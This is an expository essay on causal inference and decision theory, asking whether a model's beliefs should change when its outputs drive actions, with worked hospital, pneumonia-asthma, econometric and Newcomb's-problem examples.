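# Whether a model's appropriate beliefs depend on what actions its outputs will drive

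## Forecasting an outcome and choosing an action

Statistical models, including the language models behind current AI systems, learn patterns from past data. A model is a forecaster when people use its outputs only as predictions, and an actor when its outputs are actions or determine which action someone takes. A system can switch between these roles without any change to the model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes this in automated decision systems, many of which are designed to solve prediction problems but in practice put whole policies into effect.

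Decision theory, causal inference and epistemology (the theory of knowledge) are all relevant to whether such a change of role should alter what the model believes. A model's belief here means the probability it assigns to a claim. A correlation that gives accurate forecasts can still cause harm when used to choose actions. For example, doctors tend to give strong drugs to very ill patients, so learning that a patient received one is good evidence that the patient is in danger, but not a reason to withhold the drug.

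### One hospital, two sets of numbers

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half severely ill and half mildly ill. Its doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The results are as follows.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, drug | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Severe, no drug | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Mild, drug | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Mild, no drug | 400 | 40 | 10% |
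| All who got the drug | 500 | 165 | 33% |
| All who did not | 500 | 100 | 20% |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, but overall, patients who got it die more often than patients who did not. A forecaster that knows only whether a patient got the drug should put the risk of death at 33% if they did and 20% if they did not. Anyone who bets at those odds on patients from this hospital will break even on average. These figures are observational probabilities, written P(death | drug) and P(death | no drug). An observational probability is how likely an outcome is, given that an action was observed.

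A prescribing system given only the last two rows of the table would pick the option with the lower death rate and withhold the drug from everyone. It would predict 200 deaths per 1,000 patients, but 350 would die, because 60% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones die without the drug. Treating everyone would have led to 225 deaths, and the doctors' mixed practice, from which the system learned, led to 265.

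Someone choosing an action needs interventional probabilities, which give the chance of an outcome if someone imposes the action, regardless of what would normally lead to it. In this hospital, they are P(death | do(drug)) = 22.5% and P(death | do(no drug)) = 35%.

The two sets of numbers differ because severity influences both who gets the drug and who dies. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes a starker case, in which a doctor gives an expensive treatment to the very ill and a cheap one to the fairly healthy. The treatments work equally well, but the expensive one is associated with worse outcomes purely because of the doctor's policy, meaning the rule for choosing an action in each situation. For prediction, the paper calls a model's reliance on such correlations "a feature, not a bug", since a predictor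 that ignored them would throw away information.

### What the do-operator removes

Write S for severity, A for the treatment and Y for the outcome. The hospital's records then come from three separate mechanisms:

P(S, A, Y) = P(S) · P(A | S) · P(Y | A, S)

The first term is the mix of patients, the middle one is the doctors' prescribing habit, and the last is how the drug and illness together affect survival. To compute the result of do(A = drug), one deletes the middle term, fixes A at "drug", and leaves the other terms unchanged. The prescribing habit no longer determines who gets treated, so treatment is no longer evidence of severity. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the same operation with the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. The reading on a working gauge is excellent evidence of the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge and forcing the needle to zero doesn't change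 that pressure.

An experiment that assigned the drug at random would measure the interventional probabilities directly. Sometimes ordinary records will do. A back-door path, as the survey *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* defines it, is a path between action and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the action, such as drug ← severity → death. A set of variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion if it blocks every such path and contains nothing that lies causally downstream of the action. The back-door adjustment formula then gives

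P(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(Y | A, Z = z) · P(Z = z), summing over the values z.

Severity satisfies the criterion in the hospital, so

P(death | do(drug)) = 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 22.5%

P(death | do(no drug)) = 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 35%

The forecaster's sum for a treated patient is 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 33%. It uses the same death rates as the actor's sum but different weights. The forecaster gives severe illness a weight of 80% because four in five of the patients whom the doctors treated were severely ill. The actor gives it a weight of 50% because its own decision to treat everyone provides no information about how ill any patient is.

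All this requires that somebody recorded severity. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* shows that measuring every direct cause of the action is enough to make the adjustment. Without such measurements, the problem may be unsolvable however large the sample. Suppose the records show only 165 deaths among 500 treated patients and 100 deaths among 500 untreated ones. Those counts fit both the hospital above and one where all patients are alike, doctors prescribe by tossing a coin, and the drug raises the risk of death from 20% to 33%. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated (its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies) without identifying which hospital it is in, but an actor that wants to save lives needs to identify it, because it should treat everyone in the first hospital and nobody in the second.

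If the actor can instead see how ill each patient is, the ordinary forecast for a severe patient on the drug, 40%, is also the right number to act on. In this example, confounding misleads the actor only when the actor sees less than the doctors saw.

### Expected utility

Death rates alone do not determine which treatment to choose, because treatments also have drawbacks. In the standard theory of choice, each outcome has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. An act's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability under that act, and according to the theory one should choose the act with the highest expected utility. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) write a policy's expected utility as an average under do(decision), with the decision set by the policy.

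If survival counts as 1, death counts as 0, and the drug's side effects subtract 0.1, then treating everyone has an expected utility of 0.775 − 0.1 = 0.675, against 0.65 for treating nobody. Using the observational probabilities instead reverses the order, with 0.57 for treating and 0.80 for not treating. Evidential and causal decision theory differ on which kind of probability to use. In evidential decision theory, one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news, whereas in causal decision theory, one should choose the act with the best expected effects.

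Treating only the severe patients is better than treating everyone or no one. The drug raises survival from 0.40 to 0.50 in severe patients but lowers it from 0.90 to 0.85 in mild ones, so a hospital that follows this policy achieves an average survival of 0.70. In its records, 50% of treated patients die, compared with 10% of untreated ones. The drug therefore looks harmful if the records omit severity, and it looks worse as doctors get better at giving it only to the patients who need it.

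### From predicting text to acting

Language models move from forecasting to acting in the course of their training. In pretraining, developers train a model on a very large body of text to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these step-by-step predictions:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

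The result is a base model, which forecasts text. Suppose a base model was trained on the hospital's notes and the notes never mentioned severity. It should continue a note about a treated patient with a death 33% of the time, because any other rate would give it a worse training score.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it to imitate examples of good responses, or use comparisons between responses to train it to produce the kind people prefer. They also have it attempt tasks and reward success, such as writing a program that passes its tests, which makes the outputs that led to the reward more likely. After post-training, the model's output may be a command that runs on a computer or advice that a doctor follows.

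Post-training starts from the pretrained model, and much of what the model learned from text survives. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its model Claude to behave, gives the role of human text in training as a reason to expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. Correlations learned from that text can also survive post-training. Nothing in the outline above separates regularities that hold under intervention from those that merely reflect what doctors and writers used to do. Post-training might still separate some of them, but whether it does is an empirical question.

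### How economists met the problem

Economists faced the same difficulty in the 1940s, when they began building systems of equations to advise governments. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, credits Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist, with recognizing it. In a 1943 paper, Haavelmo distinguished "passive predictions" from "government planning" and showed that the coefficient a planner needs in an equation can differ from the slope a statistician would fit to the data.

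Suppose households spend half of each extra unit of income, give or take some random variation, and national income is consumption plus investment. Consumption and income then raise each other. If the random part of consumption and the level of investment vary independently and by equal amounts, a forecaster who sees income one unit above average should expect consumption to be 0.75 units above average. But if a government adjusts its own expenditure to hold income one unit higher, consumption will rise by only 0.5 units. Haavelmo calculated the effect of such a policy by replacing the equation for income with one in which government spending keeps income at the chosen level, while leaving the equations for consumption and investment unchanged. Pearl traces the do-operator back to this step.

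*Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) sets out Jacob Marschak's argument about when a government needs this kind of knowledge, from his 1953 essay on economic measurement for policy and prediction. If a government has tried a policy before, and economists can correct for other changes in circumstances, past relationships are enough to forecast its effects. They are not enough for a new policy, such as a tax on a commodity that no one has taxed, because there are no past data on its effect. But a proportional tax reaches buyers as a higher price, and prices have varied in the past, so an economist who knows the demand and supply curves can insert the tax and solve for the new price and quantity. Marschak added that different decisions require different parameters. For example, an economist needs only the demand curve to judge how an outside change in price affects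 consumers. The decision therefore determines how much of the causal structure a person has to know, even if it doesn't change the structure itself.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas accepted that the large economic models of the day forecast well over short periods, but argued that this was no evidence that they could compare policies, because the behaviour they described depended on what people expected policy to be. One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of inflation to go with high employment and output. In his model, sellers see the price of their own good but not the general price level, so they mistake part of a general rise for extra demand and produce more. Only unexpected inflation has this effect. If each point of it adds half a point to output and people expect 2% inflation, output will be one point above trend in years with 4%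 inflation, and a forecaster can rely on that pattern. But if the government aims for 4% every year, sellers come to expect 4% and the extra output disappears.

A new inflation policy changes how sellers respond to prices, whereas the hospital's new prescribing rule leaves the drug's effect on each kind of patient unchanged. Deleting one mechanism and keeping the others therefore gives the wrong answer in Lucas's economy. Pearl replies that the planner should instead compute the effect of the whole intervention, including its side effects. That seems right, but it requires a model that contains those side effects. It is less clear how often Lucas's mechanism was actually to blame, since Heckman judges the evidence that policy shifts moved the parameters of economic models to be mixed at best. He also notes that naive forecasting models often did better than the elaborate causal ones, which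 suggests that selecting models for forecasting accuracy need not favour those useful to a planner.

### Three readings of the question

A person who asks whether a model's appropriate beliefs depend on the actions its outputs will drive could mean any of three things.

Perhaps the appropriate belief stays the same and only the question changes. Both the 33% and the 22.5% follow from the same hospital table, so a forecaster and someone choosing an action can agree on every fact and still need different numbers. Pearl treats economic models this way: people can use one model to answer many queries, but they are responsible for asking the right one. This view is convincing for a system that has the whole table, but less so for one that has learned only the bottom two rows, because it can't calculate the interventional number from those rows, however carefully the query is worded.

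Or perhaps the belief itself should change. Suppose the actor takes over the prescribing and treats everyone. The share of treated patients who are severe falls from four in five to half, and 22.5% of all treated patients die. The old 33% is now wrong even as a forecast. A model that wrote a prescription itself and still treats it as a sign of severe illness is mistaken about the patient. Someone who thinks the belief should stay can answer that the 33% applied only to patients whom the doctors had chosen to treat, and that it remains true of them. The disagreement then depends on whether the model keeps track of who chose the treatment. Some philosophers hold the more radical view that the stakes of acting on a belief affect whether one is justified in holding it.

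A forecast can also influence the outcome it is about, in which case it is called performative. Suppose the hospital publishes its forecast that 20% of untreated patients will die, and doctors react by no longer prescribing the drug. Untreated patients now include all the severe ones, and 35% of them die. A different forecast might have led to different prescriptions and so to a different death rate. The forecaster therefore has no fixed death rate to predict. At most, it can look for a forecast that comes true once people have reacted to it, and there may be several of those, or none.

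## Why accurate risk predictions can recommend the wrong treatment

A risk prediction can point to the wrong treatment before anyone has reacted to it. Medical records show how patients fared after doctors had treated them, so the recorded outcomes already contain the effects of treatment. A model that learns to predict death from a patient's features x therefore learns an average over the treatments a that such patients used to receive:

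P(death | x) = Σ P(a | x) · P(death | x, a), summing over the treatments a.

The weights P(a | x) come from the doctors' habits. Suppose 95% of patients with some condition went to intensive care and 5% of those patients died, while 25% of the others died. The predicted risk for the condition is then 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%. This is accurate as long as doctors keep sending nearly all of these patients to intensive care. If a hospital takes the 6% to mean that they don't need intensive care and stops providing it, about 25% of them will die, assuming that the patients who went without it before were typical.

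### Asthma and pneumonia

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh ran into this problem in the 1990s while trying to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which would cost less and be more comfortable for the patients. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The models predicted whether each patient would die in hospital from up to 46 facts about them, such as their age, their blood pressure and whether they had asthma. About 11% of the patients died.

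The researchers built the models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The predictions were good. For each of seven of the models, no more than two patients died among the tenth of test patients with the lowest predicted risk (about 435 people).

One method produced readable if-then rules. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), one of these rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but the rule matched the records. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma probably notice trouble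 breathing earlier and so reach a hospital sooner.

The plan was to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. A hospital that followed the asthma rule would have been more likely to send asthmatic patients home, away from the care that had made their risk low.

The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but nobody could tell what it had learned. The team assumed that it had learned the asthma pattern too, and worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. They never used it on patients, and preferred logistic regression, in which anyone can see the weight on asthma and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the same patients. It adds up separate risk scores for each feature and for a few pairs of features. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the patient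 who died in 85.7% of pairs, against 84.3% for logistic regression. It also learned the asthma pattern, and gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care.

Testing the models on more patients from the same hospitals could not have exposed the problem. Doctors had treated those patients the same way, so the asthma pattern improved the test scores. Caruana recommends keeping the asthma feature and correcting its effect after training, rather than deleting it. Without the feature, a retrained model could recover part of the pattern from related features such as wheezing, where it would be harder to find.

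The corrected value is less obvious. Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the effect of asthma to zero or redrawing it as an increase in risk, but the right number can't be found in the records. The Pittsburgh researchers knew their records had this limitation. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) pointed out that their data covered only hospital patients, so their rules predicted the risk of dying in hospital. Using such rules for triage requires assuming that patients who rarely die in hospital would rarely die at home. Cooper and colleagues state the same assumption. They note that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would provide ideal data but would be unethical, since it would send some severely ill people home. They suggest instead randomizing which doctors receive the model's advice.

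The accepted explanation of the asthma pattern is partly a guess. The 46 features describe the patients' condition and not their treatment, and Caruana recalls that the project's doctors called the pattern "probably" true. Alternatively, doctors may have admitted asthmatic patients with milder pneumonia while sending home other patients who were just as ill. The asthmatic patients in the data would then have been safer to begin with, and some might have done well at home. Both explanations fit the records, but they call for different corrections to the model.

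### What no amount of records can settle

Similarly, the hospital death rates in the previous section, 33% with the drug and 20% without it, could have come from either a helpful drug or a harmful one. Of the 500 treated patients, 165 died. If doctors had treated all 1,000 patients, those 165 would still have died, but the records don't show how many of the other 500 would have. That number could be anywhere from 0 to 500, so P(death | do(drug)) lies between 16.5% and 66.5%. By the same reasoning, P(death | do(no drug)) lies between 10% and 60%.

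Giving the drug to everyone instead of no one could thus prevent up to 435 deaths per 1,000 patients or cause up to 565. Records of a million more patients from the same hospital would make the death rates more precise but wouldn't narrow this range. For any yes-or-no treatment and outcome, the range calculated this way is 100 percentage points wide and includes zero. Finding out even whether the drug helps or harms requires an experiment or an assumption about how doctors chose whom to treat.

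Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem. They sort questions into three layers, which correspond to seeing, doing and imagining. The first covers what a symptom indicates about a disease, for example, the second whether an aspirin will cure a headache, and the third what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the headache would have stopped without the aspirin. According to the theorem, complete knowledge of one layer almost never determines the answers to all questions in the layers above it. Here "almost never" means that exceptions exist but are as rare among possible systems of causes as getting exactly one half when picking a random number between 0 and 1. Two systems can produce identical observations and still respond differently to an intervention,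 so more observational data or computing power doesn't help.

We can still learn about causes from records, but the theorem means that some causal knowledge has to come from elsewhere. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summed this up as "no causes in, no causes out". The adjustment for severity in the previous section relied on the assumption that severity was the only confounder. In Pittsburgh, the outside knowledge came from doctors who knew what usually happens to a pneumonia patient with asthma.

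Bareinboim and colleagues place ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict labels from examples, in the layer of seeing. They place reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards, in the layer of doing. An accurate model may therefore lack the information needed to choose actions well. Whether it has that information depends on the kind of data it learned from and what else its developers built in.

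### Causal blind spots in clinical models

The Pittsburgh team caught the asthma rule before it affected anyone, but many models now in use raise the same problem. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues identify "causal blind spots" in three common ways of dealing with treatment when building a prediction model (*The risks of risk assessment*, 2024; published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2025).

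Some developers include treatment among the predictors. The PREDICT study did this when it used the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand to predict their risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes medication to lower it, the model predicts a risk of 11%. For the same woman without medication, it predicts 8%. This is probably because people on medication had a history of high blood pressure, which raised their risk and which the model didn't include. A doctor who attributed the difference to the medication itself might conclude that she should stop taking it.

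Adding more predictors can make the problem worse. Researchers in Britain analysed the records of more than 17 million adults and found that, after adjustment for other factors, current smokers had a lower risk of dying from covid-19 than non-smokers. They warned against interpreting this as an effect of smoking, but policy-makers at first interpreted it that way, and France almost excluded smokers from its measures to shield vulnerable people. The researchers had adjusted for respiratory disease, which smoking causes. Comparing smokers and non-smokers with the same lung health leaves out the harm smoking does by damaging the lungs.

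Controlling for lung disease can also create a misleading correlation. A non-smoker with lung disease is more likely than a smoker with lung disease to have some other weakness, perhaps genetic, and that weakness may make covid-19 more deadly. Smokers then look safer. Statisticians call lung disease a collider here because smoking and the other weakness both cause it. The way data is collected can have the same effect. If people join a health app either because they rarely exercise or because they feel ill, the users who exercise a lot will tend to be the ones who feel ill, and exercise will seem linked to infection.

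Other developers use data only from patients who received a treatment, or only from those who didn't. The same problem remains, because doctors had reasons for treating some patients and not others. A review of models for patients on heart-lung bypass machines found that all 58 studies had used data only from patients who received the therapy, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. These models contain no information about what happens to patients without the machine.

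A third group of developers leave out treatment, so their models predict risk under current care. The asthma rule and QRISK3 are examples. Doctors in Britain use QRISK3 to estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years and to decide whether to prescribe statins, but its developers ignored statins that people began taking during those ten years. A patient may have a low predicted risk because similar people later started treatment. If doctors act on the predictions, treatment changes again and the predictions may stop being accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes how a prediction can also come true because doctors act on it, to the patient's harm.

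Van Geloven and colleagues ask developers to first state which decision a model should support, then predict the risk under each option, for instance with and without statins. They call this prediction under interventions. It requires data on confounders and on when patients started and stopped treatment. They also want reporting guidelines to cover the role of treatment in a model, and they recommend trials that compare patients' outcomes in hospitals that use the model and hospitals that don't. Models that aren't suitable for guiding treatment could still help with care planning or psychological support.

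These requirements are hard to meet because randomized trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patients, while ordinary records often lack the necessary measurements. The paper supports the requirements with examples of how doctors could misread a model, but it doesn't measure how often they do or how many patients have been harmed as a result.

### What the user believes about past patients

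Whether a correct prediction helps can depend on who reads it. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Carcassi and Cinà, 2026) describes an oncologist whose model predicts that a patient has two months to live. If the patients in the training data received minimal treatment, heavy treatment might extend this patient's life. If they received the heaviest treatment available, palliative care is probably better, because more treatment would mainly add side effects.

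To study the problem, Nyberg and colleagues simulated a doctor who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. In the simulated world, a cancer patient's survival in months is

survival = 12 − 0.1 × weight + 1 × dose,

plus a little random variation. Patients weigh 80 units on average, and past doctors gave a dose of about one eighth of a patient's weight plus two. A typical patient thus received 12 units and lived for 16 months. The prediction model is a simple regression, based on 1,000 such patients, that predicts survival from weight and ignores the dose.

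The simulated doctor uses a new patient's weight and the model's prediction to revise beliefs about past dosing and the drug's effect. The doctor then chooses between 10 and 20 units. The higher dose actually adds ten months, but the doctor gives it only if the doctor expects it to add at least five.

In a simplified version of the calculation, suppose the doctor knows that a patient of average weight would live for 4 months without the drug. A prediction of 16 months then implies that past treatment added 12 months. A doctor who knows that past patients received 12 units will conclude that each unit adds one month and give the higher dose. But a doctor who believes they received 30 units will conclude that each unit adds only 0.4 months. The extra 10 units in the higher dose then seem to add only 4 months, so this doctor gives the lower dose and the patient loses 10 months of life. If the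 doctor had started with the right belief about the drug and never seen the prediction, they would have given the higher dose.

The prediction can also correct a mistake. Suppose another doctor is right about past dosing but thinks each unit adds only 0.3 months. This doctor expects patients to survive 7.6 months, sees a prediction of 16 months, and concludes the drug works better than expected.

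Nyberg and colleagues found both patterns in the full simulations, where the doctor is uncertain about several things at once. Predictions improved outcomes when the doctor was wrong only about the drug's effect. They could make outcomes worse when the doctor was wrong about how past patients were dosed, how much they weighed or how long they tended to live. The simulation has only one confounder and a very simple model, and real doctors don't carry out Bayesian updates, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about actual clinics. But the simulated doctor reasons perfectly and can still go wrong in this way, so better reasoning alone wouldn't solve the problem. The doctor needs to know how the earlier patients were treated. Recent guidelines recommend that developers tell users this, but Nyberg and colleagues assumed the developers hadn't, which they describe as common now. They expect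 the same results for an AI system that acts on another model's predictions.

In this example the forecast can stay as it is. A user can work out the drug's effect from it, but only if they know the past dosing.

### Decisions that need only a forecast

For some decisions, none of this matters. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a person deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought with one deciding whether to take an umbrella. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, but the second only needs to know how likely rain is. Their argument can be put in terms of a payoff u that depends on an action A and an outcome Y. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

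du/dA = ∂u/∂A + (∂u/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂A).

The term ∂u/∂A is the direct benefit of the action, which may depend on the outcome. An umbrella is useful if it rains and a nuisance if it doesn't, so calculating this term requires a forecast of Y. The rest of the formula is the benefit of changing the outcome. It is zero for the umbrella, which doesn't affect the weather, but it is the only reason to do the rain dance.

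If getting wet is five times as bad as carrying an umbrella, taking one is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. The relevant forecast is the chance of rain given the clouds, not P(rain | umbrella), which is high because people carry umbrellas when they expect rain. The decision also depends on the causal fact that umbrellas keep people dry, which is already known without a study.

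Kleinberg and colleagues apply this reasoning to hip and knee replacements. Patients need months to recover before they benefit, so the operation does little for someone who will soon die of another illness. Predicting who will die can help identify such patients, as long as the operation itself has little effect on whether they die.

The pneumonia models can serve a similar purpose for insurers. Caruana points out that an insurer setting its prices and reserves wants to know how many asthmatic patients will die under their usual care. The asthma pattern makes the insurer's estimates more accurate. He concludes that whether a learned model is correct depends on its use. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the unedited pneumonia model as correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before it guides treatment.

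Asthmatic patients died less often under the usual care, whether the insurer or the hospital is using the model. But the hospital also needs to know how many would die if sent home. If developers edit the model to give asthmatic patients a higher risk, it will forecast deaths under the usual care less accurately. A model that reports a single "risk" can't serve both purposes, but one that reports risk under each kind of care could. The insurer can safely use the forecast only while its prices don't affect treatment. If it began refusing to pay for intensive care because asthmatic patients seemed to be at low risk, it would be making the same mistake as a hospital that sent them home for that reason.

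### Choosing well with a biased estimate

Even when an action affects the outcome, a good choice may not require a good estimate of the effect. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that the estimates only need to rank the options correctly, so errors that leave the order unchanged do no harm. A biased prediction with little random error can therefore lead to better choices than an unbiased but noisy estimate of the effect.

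Suppose a hospital has enough of a new treatment for only one of two equally large groups of patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate without treatment | 15% | 10% |
| Death rate with treatment | 9% | 8% |
| Deaths prevented per 100 treated | 6 | 2 |

The hospital's extensive records from before the treatment existed show death rates of 15% in group A and 10% in the other group. If it treats the group at higher risk, it will prevent 6 deaths per 100 patients treated. The death rates would be far too high as estimates of the treatment's benefit in percentage points, but they rank the two groups correctly.

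A small randomized trial would estimate the benefit without bias. Suppose its estimate for each group has a standard error, the typical size of its random error, of 4 percentage points. The difference between the two estimated benefits will average 4 points, with a standard error of √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7, so group B will appear to benefit more about 24% of the time. A hospital that follows the trial will prevent 0.76 × 6 + 0.24 × 2 ≈ 5 deaths per 100 patients on average, which is fewer than a hospital that relies on the old records will prevent.

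Now suppose the records come from a later period, when doctors gave the treatment to everyone in group A and nobody in group B. In these records, 9% of group A and 10% of group B died. Past treatment has reversed the order of the death rates, as it did for asthma, so the hospital will choose group B and prevent only 2 deaths per 100 patients. It would do better to follow the noisy trial. Ranking patients by risk works if those at highest predicted risk also benefit most, and the hospital can't check this from the records alone.

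Fernández-Loría and Provost don't advise against experiments or deny that effect estimates are useful. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) gives such estimates a more central role. It defines the expected effect of treatment for patients with features s as

τ(s) = E[R(1) − R(0) | S = s],

where R(1) and R(0) are the results with and without treatment, and higher values are better. One can then treat exactly those patients for whom τ(s) is above zero. The review also calls causal effect learning a "safeguard", because it makes explicit the assumptions that a decision relies on, such as the absence of unmeasured confounders. A ranking by risk offers no such protection. If the new treatment killed patients in both groups, the hospital's old records would still tell it to treat group A.

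## Whether a chooser should treat its own choice as evidence

Some decisions are evidence about facts that the chooser can't affect. For example, a person's decision to smoke might be evidence about their genes, whereas a hospital's decision to treat everyone is no evidence of how ill its patients are. Philosophers disagree about whether choosers should take such evidence into account when deciding. Weirich (2015), in a review of Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes the dispute as being about whether choosing rationally means aiming for good effects or good news.

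Evidential and causal decision theory both give each act a score. Write s for a possible state of the world and u(a, s) for the utility of doing a in that state. In evidential decision theory, the score is

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s), summing over the states s.

The weights are the probabilities the chooser would have after learning that they had done a. Causal decision theory has several versions. In David Lewis's, each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the chooser cares about depend on what the chooser does, and the score is

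U(a) = Σ P(K) · u(a, K), summing over the hypotheses K.

These weights are the same for every act, so what an act would reveal can't affect its score. Other versions use the probability that state s would come about if one did act a, which amounts to replacing P(s | a) with P(s | do(a)). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that the versions agree whenever their background assumptions hold. Evidential and causal theory usually agree too. For example, studying for an exam makes a student more likely to pass, so it is also evidence that the student will pass.

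### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which they disagree comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A chooser can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the chooser to take only that box, and nothing if it expected them to take both. Suppose it predicts correctly for 99% of people who take one box and 99% of people who take both.

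| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If utility is proportional to money, the evidential scores are

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

For the causal scores, let p be the chooser's probability that the million is in the box. Then

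U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both) = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

An evidential chooser therefore takes one box, while a causal chooser takes both, whatever p is. Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the evidential score favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, so the conflict doesn't require a nearly perfect predictor.

The two choosers can agree on all the facts, including that 99% of people who take one box find the million. The evidential chooser bases the decision on P(million | one box) = 99% and P(million | both) = 1%. The causal chooser uses P(million | do(one box)) and P(million | do(both)), which both equal p. Traders who bet on what will happen if a company makes some decision must choose between the same two kinds of probability.

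The value of p depends on what the chooser expects to do. If they think they are equally likely to take one box or both, p is 50% and the causal scores are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both. If they have almost settled on taking both, p falls to about 1% and the causal chooser expects about $11,000 from taking both, as the evidential chooser would. But the causal chooser expects only $10,000 from taking one box, while the evidential chooser expects $990,000.

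People who face the problem disagree as well. In a 1992 experiment that Neal discusses, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice, and 65% took one box. The program didn't exist and the stakes were around a dollar, so it is unclear how many would have taken one box with a real predictor and a larger sum.

### The smoking lesion

Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking doesn't cause cancer. Instead, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke. Half the population has the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of the others. Cancer develops in 40% of people with the lesion and 5% of people without it, whether or not they smoke. The lesion thus plays the same part as severity did in the hospital, and

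P(cancer | smoke) = 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 33%

P(cancer | don't smoke) = 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 12%

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = P(cancer | do(don't smoke)) = 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 22.5%

If the pleasure of smoking has a value of 1 and cancer has a value of −100, a simple application of evidential decision theory gives −32 for smoking and −12 for abstaining. Causal decision theory gives −21.5 for smoking and −22.5 for abstaining. A person who abstains because of the evidential scores gives up a pleasure without making cancer any less likely.

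Nearly everyone who has written about this case, including Ahmed, thinks the person should smoke. Since Ahmed defends evidential decision theory, he needs to show that the theory doesn't really imply that the person should abstain.

### The tickle defence

The usual way to show this is the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. Evidential decision theory requires choosers to consider everything they know, including what they know about their own motives. If the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a craving (the "tickle"), a person who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and choosing to smoke provides no more.

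Suppose 90% of people with the lesion have the craving, compared with 10% of people without it. Seven in eight people with the craving smoke, and so do one in eight people without it. These figures produce the same smoking rates as before, 80% and 20%. But among people with the craving, smokers and abstainers are equally likely to have the lesion, so

P(cancer | smoke, craving) = P(cancer | don't smoke, craving) = 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 36.5%.

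The evidential scores for a person with the craving are now −35.5 for smoking and −36.5 for abstaining, so both theories favour smoking. The same reasoning applies to a person who has no craving but would still enjoy a cigarette, since their risk is 8.5% whether or not they smoke.

Conditioning on the craving blocks the back-door path between smoking and cancer, so a person who knows their own craving is like a doctor who can see how ill each patient is. A forecaster who sees only that someone smokes should still put their risk at 33%, but the smoker needs a different number because they know more. A model commits the error called self-delusion when it fails to use this kind of knowledge and treats its own action as evidence about hidden facts.

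Eells applied the same argument to Newcomb's problem. If the chooser's beliefs and desires cause both the choice and the prediction, a chooser who knows those beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction by choosing. P(million | one box) and P(million | both) are then equal, and evidential decision theory favours taking both boxes.

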